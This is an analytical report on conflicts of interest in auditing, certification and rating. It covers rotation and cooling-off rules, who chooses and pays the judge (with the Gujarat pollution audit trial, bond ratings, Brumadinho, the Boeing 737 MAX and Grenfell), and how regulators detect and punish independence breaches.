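| Rule | Applies to | Maximum years on the audit | Minimum years off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, for listed companies | Lead partner and reviewing partner | 5 | 5 |
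| | Other audit partners | 7 | 2 |
| IESBA, for listed companies and other public-interest clients | Lead partner | 7 | 5 |
| | Quality reviewer | 7 | 3 |
| | Other key partners | 7 | 2 |
| EU, for public-interest clients | Key partners | 7 | 3 |
| | The whole firm | 10, with extensions | 4 |

Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set the five-year limit in the United States, and the SEC added the five-year waiting period, as FindLaw notes. The SEC exempts firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed clients, provided the PCAOB reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. Without that exemption, a firm with only two qualified partners might have nobody to take over an audit.

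Rotation can be weak when the break is short. Under IESBA's earlier rule, partners had to leave after seven years but could return after two, so one person could serve for 14 years out of 16, as IESBA pointed out. IESBA then lengthened the break to five years for lead partners and three for quality reviewers, according to FM magazine's *5 things you need to know about the new international ethics code*. The seven years are cumulative under IESBA's *Close-Off Document*, so a partner who takes a single year off does not restart the count.

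EU member states can let a company keep its audit firm for up to 20 years if it invites competing bids after the first ten, or up to 24 if it then appoints two firms to audit it jointly. In exceptional cases, a national regulator can let the firm stay for up to two more years. After that, neither the firm nor any member of its international network can audit the company for four years, explains Accountancy Europe (2022), the profession's European association. American accountants lobbied successfully against firm rotation in 2002, according to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011). The PCAOB considered it again from 2011 but did not adopt it.

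Opponents of mandatory rotation say that a new auditor does not know the business and may miss things, and some evidence supports them. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found that accounts were of lower quality in the second and third years of an audit firm's relationship with a client than in the fourth to eighth, with no decline after that. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years. But companies in these studies mostly changed auditors by choice, and a company that is hiding something has a reason to change. Cameran and colleagues (2015) studied audits in Italy, which has long required firm rotation, and found that quality was lower in the first three years after a forced change than later on. Because those changes were compulsory, the result is harder to attribute to companies with something to hide.

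Rotating only the partner is less disruptive, since the rest of the team keeps its knowledge of the client. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied 2,385 compulsory partner rotations at the six largest American audit firms between 2008 and 2014. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reported that, on average, audit quality was unrelated to how long the partner had served, except when measured by announcements of corrected accounts. The rotations therefore did little visible harm, but also brought little of the benefit expected from a new partner. Five years may be too short for familiarity to do much damage, in which case the study cannot show what would happen without a limit.

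The best evidence for partner rotation comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors corrected clients' draft accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The departing partner seems to work more carefully because a colleague will soon see the files, and the new partner seems to notice errors.

That benefit depends on the successor being willing to find fault. A new partner who trained under the old one, works in the same office and shares the profits has good reasons not to. Two partners may also exchange roles, with the former lead partner reviewing the successor's work. To prevent this, Australia's accounting standards board, APESB, proposed in *Exposure Draft 02/21* (2021) that a lead partner wait two years before becoming quality reviewer for the same client. If the same few partners keep returning to a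 client's audit, or new partners never question an old decision, the rotation is probably a formality. Rotating firms avoids this problem but loses much more knowledge, and the new firm still wants to keep the client.

### Waiting periods between jobs

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top financial officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The wording quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Auditor Independence* restricts the audit firm, not the auditor who changes jobs. An auditor can take such a job immediately, but the company would then have to find another audit firm, so in practice most companies would rather wait.

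The SEC applies the rule to anyone in a position to influence the accounts, including directors. The SEC staff's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017) says that a job at a subsidiary can count too. The wait can last much longer than a year because of how the SEC counts it. Suppose a company's financial year ends in December and it files its annual report at the end of February. If someone who last worked on its audit in April 2026 became its finance chief before January 2028, the company would lose its audit firm.

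Such moves were fairly common before the Act. Sawayda's *Auditor Independence* cites an estimate that about 6 per cent of some 3,000 companies hired former auditors into senior financial jobs between 1985 and 2002. It also describes a later case in which the flooring company Lumber Liquidators made a former auditor its interim finance chief. The appointment was allowed because the auditor had last worked on the company's accounts more than 18 months earlier, though many people consider a one-year wait too short.

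A longer waiting period would not address the problem of auditors who discuss a job with a client while still working on its audit. The SEC expects the largest audit firms to take these auditors off the audit immediately and review their work. The company's own audit committee can also invoke an emergency exception to the waiting period if it decides that the appointment is in investors' interests. Frequent use of this exception would be a bad sign, as would a series of auditors joining clients as soon as the waiting period ends.

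Other parts of finance have similar rules. Since 2005 a senior US bank examiner has had to wait a year before working for a bank they examined, and the law penalises the individual examiner for a breach. When an analyst leaves a credit rating agency for a company whose rating they helped to set within the past year, the agency must check whether the move influenced the rating. But the codes for ordinary financial advisers set no waiting period.

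Medicine has few comparable rules. AHA and ACC panellists must disclose their ties from the six months before the panel's first meeting and may not add relevant ones until the guideline is published. A cardiologist whose consulting contract ended seven months before the meeting counts as having no such tie, and one who sells shares just before it is free of that tie immediately. The procedures do not stop a panellist from signing a contract with a manufacturer the day after publication. The NSPE code also sets no fixed waiting period for engineers, who have only the duties of disclosure and consent that apply to any new job. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds a similar gap in a standard for AI evaluators, which covers only simultaneous employment.

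### When experts are scarce

All these rules assume that somebody else can do the work, which may not be true in a small field. If only twenty surgeons in a country implant a particular device, its maker has probably trained or paid most of them. A panel may need these surgeons' knowledge to write a good guideline, but may judge the device too favourably if it includes them.

The AHA and ACC have relaxed several of their rules since the American Heart Association's *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2021).

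| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period before the first meeting that counts | 12 months | 6 months |
| Members with a relevant tie | May discuss, but not draft or vote | May discuss, but not vote |
| Chair | No relevant ties | Relevant ties allowed if not "significant" |
| Combined payments of up to $10,000 | No general exemption | Not treated as relevant |
| Guideline peer reviewers | 51% free of relevant ties | No such quota |

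The organisations still require at least 51 per cent of each panel to be free of relevant ties, and they now bar company directors. They do not explain the changes, but a shortage of experts without ties may be the reason. Such a shortage would be a better reason to let conflicted specialists contribute text than to relax the rule for chairs. Under both versions, the chair does not need to be an expert in the topic, so the organisations could look for one well outside the field.

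Governments often grant waivers when experts without conflicts are scarce. US law generally forbids outside advisers to take part in government decisions that affect their own finances, but an agency can waive the ban if its need for the person outweighs the risk. Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings of committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict, yet only 1 per cent of committee members were recused. Excluding the conflicted members' votes would not have changed the outcome of any meeting, but this does not measure how much those members swayed their colleagues.

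Pham-Kanter (2014) found that FDA advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, while advisers with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. An agency that cannot find anyone without ties may therefore do better to choose someone with ties to several competitors than someone with ties to only one company.

Large companies have a similar problem with auditors, since only a few firms can audit a multinational and some of them already sell it services that its auditor may not provide. The SEC's staff are reviewing the independence rules. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* that one company complained to the chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, that the rules left it no choice of auditor. Hohl denied that the SEC wanted to weaken the rules.

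A shortage of qualified experts without conflicts is a real difficulty, but also a convenient excuse, because the people who decide that nobody else is qualified often know the expert personally. An organisation that grants a waiver can make it easier to check whether anyone else was qualified by publishing its reasons and the number of other people it approached. It can also take evidence from the conflicted expert in an open session and have them leave before the panel deliberates. The panel then gets the expert's knowledge, and other specialists can dispute the evidence.

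## Choosing and paying the person who judges

Even if an auditor sells every share, refuses every gift and hands over the client every five years, the company whose accounts they judge usually still chooses and pays them. Under the same auditee-pays model, borrowers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and mine owners choose and pay the engineers who certify their dams. American hospitals pay the organisation that accredits them. Many people who work this way are honest, but the clients they judge can still dismiss them.

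### How repeat work affects a judgement

Auditors may not charge more for a favourable opinion, but a client can still replace them after an unfavourable one. Suppose a client brings an auditor £100,000 of profit a year and would normally stay for another ten years. The auditor earns the same this year whether they approve doubtful accounts or reject them. But rejecting them puts up to £1 million of future profit at risk, and the investors who would benefit from the rejection pay the auditor nothing extra for it.

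The economist Linda DeAngelo pointed out in 1981 that a firm's other clients give it a reason to stand up to any one of them, because a firm caught approving bad accounts for one client may lose the rest. The more clients a firm has, the stronger this reason is. It matters only if someone is likely to find out about the bad accounts, and it is weaker for the partner in charge, who may have one large client and a career that depends on keeping it.

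Clients' choice of auditor can bias audit results even if every auditor judges sincerely. Some auditors are stricter than others, and if companies tend to leave the strict ones, the lenient ones end up with most of the work. A code of ethics can do little about this because nobody has broken it.

Since 2002, American law has made the board's audit committee, rather than the managers, responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. This helps when managers want to hide something from the board, but it helps less when the directors also want a favorable audit.

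### Limits on fee dependence

Accountancy's code openly allows clients to pay the firms that audit them. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) says that a fee negotiated with and paid by the client always creates a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat. It adds that people who use financial statements generally accept the practice. The code therefore concentrates on cases in which a firm depends too much on one client.

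For listed companies and other public-interest clients, the threshold is 15 per cent of the firm's total fees, including fees for work other than the audit.

1. If the client exceeds 15 per cent again in 2027, the firm must consider having an accountant from outside the firm review the audit before it issues its 2027 opinion. If such a review could reduce the threat to an acceptable level, the firm must arrange one.
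2. If the client stays above 15 per cent through 2030, the firm must resign after issuing that year's opinion.
3. The firm may stay longer only if there is a compelling public-interest reason, such as a lack of other firms able to do the work. A regulator or professional body has to agree, and an outside accountant has to review every further audit before the firm issues its opinion.

For other clients the threshold is 30 per cent for five years in a row. The firm then has to consider an outside review, but never has to resign. The 15 per cent rule was still in the code in 2024, when South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, listed it in its *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs*. The revision also made firms disclose more about their fees (ICAEW, *Fees charged to audit clients*).

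These limits mostly affect small firms. Enron's fees were well under 1 per cent of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, so they would not have triggered the 15 per cent test, even though they were very important to its Houston office. IESBA recognises that a client can be too important to a single office or partner, but it sets no percentage and suggests remedies such as not letting the partner's pay depend heavily on that client.

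A percentage test also cannot address a market where every client wants leniency. An auditor with 50 clients who each provide 2 per cent of its income passes easily, but may still lose several of them if it becomes known as strict.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the factory and the regulator.

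The system already had many of the safeguards that professional codes recommend. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

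The sample was all 473 factories subject to these private audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly put 233 into a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factory had to accept the one it got.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
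- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

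Towards the end of the study, the researchers also back-checked some factories in the old system to compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution. The auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the researchers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings lay just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

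The reform cut this false reporting by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the reformed system.

Factories in the reformed system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely closed a factory or cut off its power unless pollution was many times the limit. The average reduction also depends heavily on a few extreme readings,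 and capping the top 1 per cent shrinks it by almost half, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

#### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because the sample was too small to test each part separately, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the back-checks or the higher fee. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a factory could undermine the higher fee by bribing the auditor, and back-checks would be less effective if auditors still had to attract clients by being lenient.

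Some evidence hints at the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. But that comparison is not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently back-checked also became more accurate at factories in the old system, perhaps because they expected checks there too.

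Another part of the project tested more frequent public inspections. According to a companion report by the same researchers, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled official inspections at some factories, from two to four a year. The regulator cited these factories for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. In 2018 the researchers concluded that the regulator had already been sending its inspectors to the worst polluters, so extra visits to randomly chosen factories added little.

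Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the audit reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. The gains are less certain to last, because auditors and back-checkers who meet year after year may start to cooperate.

The results are also easier to apply to some professions than to others. A second team can check a pollution reading a few days later. An auditor who estimates a bank's future loan losses may not be proved right or wrong for years, so it would be hard to pay them for accuracy. A new financial auditor also needs time to learn a large company's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning such auditors for longer than a year.

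### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P also charged them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

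S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011), a summary by the researchers, puts the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered interest by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for a typical issuer in 1974.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. This suggests that higher ratings are not necessarily worse, and that S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. Companies may also tell more to an agency they have hired, which would improve its ratings.

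Both findings could be true, since an agency can learn more from its clients and still favour the most profitable ones. Extra information alone doesn't easily explain why the rise was confined to bonds with more money at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a more recent study by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose. But a bias of a fifth of a category is small compared with what the auditors in Gujarat were doing. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that many observers still doubt that fear of fines or of a damaged reputation is enough to keep the agencies honest.

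### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. The death toll is 272 in the Brazilian charges, which include two unborn babies. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had inspected it for Vale and declared it stable four months earlier.

The subsidiary had reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. Its staff also found that the dam's stability factor, which compares its strength with the forces acting on it, was below the required level. The Centre writes that they then switched to faulty calculation methods and issued the declaration anyway. Brazilian prosecutors allege that TÜV SÜD wanted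 to keep Vale's business, and that Vale had dropped another engineering firm that would not certify the dam. TÜV SÜD has not accepted responsibility.

If the prosecutors are right, Vale's ability to hire someone else was enough to get it a good result without paying extra. The legal duty to obtain an outside certificate may even have made matters worse, because other people could treat the certificate as proof of safety.

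The courts have not yet decided whether this is what happened. A criminal trial of 16 Vale and TÜV SÜD employees opened in Belo Horizonte on 23 February 2026, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). The hearings will run into 2027. ECCHR is a human rights organisation that filed a criminal complaint against TÜV SÜD in Germany.

In Munich, about 1,500 people are suing TÜV SÜD for about €600 million, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. After hearings in May, the court announced that it would take evidence from technical experts and witnesses (Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, from the claimants' lawyers). It scheduled further hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December 2026. *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento,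 2026) reports that engineers who had certified the dam will testify. Munich prosecutors have still not charged anyone, and said in May that they expected to finish their investigation around the end of the year.

### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually and deal with them directly. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose, managed and paid the employees who checked its designs.

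The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

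The conflict does not explain everything. Boeing also withheld information from the FAA in other ways, and the committee found cases where FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing.

Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person who acts for it and give them an adviser from its own staff. Managers who interfere with the work of the people acting for the FAA risk a fine. The FAA also cannot delegate approval of new safety-critical features until it has examined the assumptions behind them. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the work had made retaliation harder, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate.

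In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. In November 2025 a federal judge granted the Justice Department's request to dismiss a criminal case against Boeing for deceiving the FAA. The department had made a $1.1 billion agreement with the company.

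The reform gives the FAA a say in choosing the engineers who judge the aircraft, but Boeing still pays them. That may be sensible, because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. But the FAA needs enough expertise of its own to notice when they withhold something.

### Building inspectors in England

Since the 1980s, most developers in England have been able to choose whether the local council or a private firm checks that a building meets the regulations. Both charge fees and lose income when developers go elsewhere, so competition gives both a reason to be accommodating.

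In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. It spread through combustible cladding that the local council, which owned the tower, had added during a refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report, in September 2024, criticised private inspectors' commercial interest in winning and keeping customers. But the inspector at Grenfell worked for the council, so a rule against private inspectors would not have prevented the disaster. The inquiry found that he was overworked and inadequately trained and had missed serious faults in the design.

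The inquiry recommended that the government appoint an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should carry out building control, and whether a national authority should take over all of it. The government accepted this in February 2025 and set up the panel that April under Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had reviewed building regulations after the fire. In December 2025 it consulted on plans for a single construction regulator.

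Since October 2023, developers of high-rise homes have had to use a public body, the Building Safety Regulator, while developers of most other buildings can still choose who checks their work. The regulator was supposed to decide on new high-rise designs within 12 weeks, but in 2025 it often took more than twice as long, and developers blamed it for delaying badly needed homes.

### Who else could choose and pay

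The conflict of interest comes from two separate powers, the power to choose the person who judges and the power to withhold that person's pay. A reform can remove one without removing the other.

| Model | Who chooses the judge | Who pays | Whom the judge may want to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The judged organisation | The judged organisation | The judged organisation |
| Random assignment | A lottery among approved judges | Anyone, at a fixed fee | Whoever approves judges for the lottery |
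| Pooled levy | Whoever runs the fund | The whole industry | The fund's managers, and the industry if it controls them |
| Public inspector | A public body | Taxpayers or compulsory fees | Ministers, or a future employer |
| User pays | Those who rely on the judgement | The same people | The largest subscribers |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer, through premiums | The insurer |

Only the combination of random assignment, central payment and back-checks is supported by a randomised trial. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list similar options for auditing AI companies but find the evidence too limited to recommend any of them.

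Random assignment addresses the problem most directly, because judges cannot win work by being lenient if a lottery assigns it. It also removes the reward for good work, so somebody has to check the quality of judgments and remove poor judges from the list. In 2010 the US Congress considered having a board assign rating agencies to certain complex securities. It told the SEC to study the idea, but the SEC never adopted it.

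Some audited organisations do not hire their own auditors, although Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market that worked this way. India's national auditor appoints the auditors of state-owned companies, and a central body has long appointed auditors for most English councils. In England, the central body kept fees low and audit firms struggled to staff the work. They finished only about 1 per cent of councils' audits for 2022–23 by the deadline. A fixed fee has to be high enough to pay for a proper audit, as it was in Gujarat.

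**A pooled levy** has the great advantage that no single company can cut off the money, but it leaves open who chooses the judge. Listed companies and brokers already fund the PCAOB, which inspects American audit firms, through a compulsory fee. The companies that pay will lobby to keep the levy small, however, and if they also control the fund, they may prefer judges who are lenient with the whole industry. The best arrangement is probably a levy fixed by law and run by people the industry cannot appoint or remove.

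**A public inspector** does not need the inspected company to renew a contract and can have legal powers that no private auditor has, such as the power to close a factory. This suits work where a mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk. But inspectors may hope for a job in the industry, and ministers may want projects finished quickly. An agency may also depend on fees from companies that can choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency that depended on such fees and that Congress abolished after the financial crisis. Public inspectors are not independent if the companies they inspect can choose between agencies, and they need enough trained staff to be useful.

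**If users pay**, the judge works for the people who rely on the judgement, but this may not remove the conflict, because users can have interests of their own. An investor who already owns a bond does not want the agency to downgrade it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor clients' positions, though less so when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated. It is also hard to get users to pay, since anyone can pass on a rating for free. Cheap photocopying is one common explanation for why the rating agencies began charging issuers. The model would hardly work for people living below a dam, who are unlikely to club together to hire an engineer.

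Insurers have a financial interest in accurate audits, because an insurer that accepts a flattering report charges too little and later pays the claims. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider insurers natural employers for auditors. The accounting professor Joshua Ronen has proposed that companies buy insurance against errors in their accounts and that the insurer appoint and pay the auditor. Insurers have inspected steam boilers on similar terms since the nineteenth century.

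But an insurer's financial interest is in the claims it will have to pay, which may be much smaller than the harm. Vale agreed to a $7 billion settlement over Brumadinho, according to Industry Europe's *Brumadinho dam case brought against Germany's TUV SUD*. An insurer whose policy covered only a small fraction of that would have had little financial reason to worry about the rest. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that demands strict inspections may lose them to one that does not, unless the law sets a minimum. And people who work for insurers can behave badly, as the insurance executive T. R. Hardin did in the Hydrolevel affair.

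## Detecting and punishing breaches in accountancy and financial services

A rule against owning a client's shares has little effect if nobody checks who owns them. In accountancy and financial services, officials routinely inspect firms' work and can find a breach before anyone complains, whereas medical and engineering boards mostly wait for a complaint.

### How breaches come to light

Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some audits at random and others because they look risky, then read parts of the files and question the auditors. In 2024, inspectors reviewed parts of more than 800 audits at 171 firms, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). In 39 per cent, they thought the auditor had signed the opinion without enough evidence.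 The rate for all audits may be lower, because the sample leans towards difficult ones. An opinion signed without enough evidence can also still be correct.

Since 2023 the inspectors have also checked compliance with some independence rules in every audit they review. For example, they look for evidence that the client's audit committee approved any non-audit services in advance. Independence accounted for 7 per cent of inspectors' written comments in 2021, 9 per cent in 2022 and 14 per cent in 2023, according to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024). The staff thought the 2023 increase might be partly due to closer checking.

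In Britain, the FRC inspects the largest audit firms every year. In 2023–24 it judged that about three quarters of the audits it reviewed at the six biggest firms were good or needed only limited improvement. American brokers can expect a FINRA examination at least every four years, and sooner if FINRA thinks they are risky. The SEC examines only about one in ten registered investment advisers each year. Many examinations that find problems end with a private letter asking the firm to fix them.

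Inspectors mainly see what is in the files, so regulators also need tips. Since 2010, American law has let the SEC pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million. It has paid out more than $2 billion. Auditors usually cannot claim an award for what they learn on an audit, but there are exceptions, including one for some who report internally first and then wait 120 days. The PCAOB accepts tips but does not pay for them.

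Firms sometimes report themselves if the terms are good enough. In 2018 the SEC offered not to fine investment advisers who admitted putting clients into expensive classes of mutual fund shares without properly disclosing that they earned fees from those shares. Ninety-five firms had agreed by September 2019 to return about $135 million to clients. Many of them had presumably filed their Form ADV brochures every year without anyone objecting.

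### EY and Sealed Air

In 2014 the packaging company Sealed Air invited accounting firms to compete for its audit. Partners at EY, one of the four largest firms, asked the company's chief accounting officer for confidential information about the competition, including details of rival bids, and he gave it to them. EY won the work. The audit committee, which is supposed to choose the auditor instead of managers, did not know about the exchange.

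The SEC was investigating Sealed Air's tax accounting when it began asking how the company had chosen its auditor. After its own review, the company dismissed the official, by then its finance chief, in June 2019 and replaced EY two months later.

The SEC found that a reasonable investor who knew the facts would have doubted EY's objectivity, because the firm owed its appointment partly to a man whose accounts it then audited. In August 2021 EY agreed to pay $10 million. Three partners paid between $15,000 and $50,000 each, and the SEC suspended them from practising before it for one to three years. The former finance chief also paid a fine and accepted a suspension. None of them admitted or denied the findings.

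Seven years had passed since the bid. A routine inspection would have been unlikely to find this breach, because a file on audit quality does not normally contain the partners' private messages about how they won the audit.

### How many cases regulators bring

The consultants Forman and Karageorge (2026), in *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors*, counted the American cases against audit firms and their staff.

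| | 2018–21, yearly average | 2022–24, yearly average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB cases | 23 | 46 | 37 |
| SEC cases | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Fines and other payments, both bodies | $20.5m | about $74m | $17.9m |

Both of the SEC's 2025 cases against auditors concerned independence. One auditor had checked accounts he had prepared himself, and the other's wife had investments in a fund company that was the auditor's client. The SEC began 506 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2025 (Brattle, 2025). Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts only ten accounting or auditing actions in 2025, including cases against companies, down 68 per cent from 2024.

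Estimates of the share of PCAOB cases about independence differ. Forman and Karageorge found allegations about ethics or independence in 8 per cent of the 37 cases, down from 19 per cent in 2022–24. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* puts the figure at 21 per cent of the 33 cases that concerned audit work. These shares amount to about three and seven cases, so the two firms must classify cases differently. Neither firm reports independence separately from other ethics issues. In an early count, Davis and Johnston found three independence cases among 17 proceedings.

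The largest penalties have mostly been for breaches other than a lack of independence. Forman and Karageorge list seven penalties of $10 million or more between 2018 and 2025, and class only one, EY's payment over Sealed Air, as an independence case. EY also paid the largest, $100 million in 2022, after staff cheated in exams that included the ethics test for accountants. NYSSCPA's *Report Looks at Enforcement Activity Against Auditors by the PCAOB* (2025) notes that nearly two thirds of the PCAOB's fines in the first nine months of 2025 were for sharing exam answers at four foreign affiliates of the largest firms. Exam cheating can be proved from emails and answer sheets, without an expert having to decide whether a judgement was biased.

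The FRC imposed about £48 million in fines in the year to March 2024, before discounts for settling. Most of that was for KPMG's audits of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. The FRC's fines for auditors' loss of independence have been much smaller. In 2018 KPMG paid £2.1 million for acting as an expert witness for the fashion company Ted Baker while auditing its accounts.

Counts of conflict-of-interest cases in financial services are hard to find. FINRA, which oversees about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 people, imposed about $60 million in fines in 2024, down from nearly $90 million the year before, and has recently barred roughly 200 people a year. Its yearly totals do not show how many of these cases involved a conflict of interest. Any such count would be unreliable, because FINRA bars many people for refusing to answer its questions, which leaves the original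 suspicion unproven.

The CFA Institute and the CFP Board publish individual sanctions but don't report a separate total for conflicts of interest. Many of the CFA Institute's cases involve candidates who broke exam rules. The CFP Board's cases range from undisclosed conflicts to personal bankruptcy and drunk driving. It usually issues dozens of public sanctions a year, among more than 100,000 certificate holders.

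### Whether few cases mean few breaches

There are only a handful of independence cases a year. The inspection reports on the four largest firms suggest that neither deterrence nor a failure to notice breaches explains this well.

The PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms in 2025 and checked independence in nearly all of them. Its inspectors found three apparent breaches at PwC, which told them that its own monitoring had found 132 in twelve months (PCAOB, 2026). The PCAOB's reports on EY and Deloitte show a similar gap, while the numbers in its report on KPMG are much smaller.

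| Firm | Apparent breaches found by inspectors | Apparent breaches the firm reported | Clients affected | Share of the firm's listed-company audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | At least 2 | 110 | 67 | About 3% |
| EY | 0 | 105 | 62 | About 4% |
| KPMG | 1 | 19 | 17 | About 2% |
| PwC | 3 | 132 | 71 | About 4% |

The four firms reported 366 apparent breaches between them. Of these, 188 were investments in audit clients, which the rules ban whatever the amount invested. At Deloitte, EY and PwC, at least 86 of the forbidden financial ties involved someone on the audit team. Deloitte also reported 12 cases of former employees working in accounting or oversight jobs at companies it audited.

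The ban on shareholdings, the simplest rule in the profession, probably stops most people but not everyone, since the breaches affected 2 to 4 per cent of the firms' audits. The firms found these breaches, reported them to the PCAOB and the clients' audit committees, and in nearly every case faced no public penalty. The SEC has not fined any of the six largest audit networks or their staff since 2022, although in 2025 it pursued the auditor whose wife had invested in a client.

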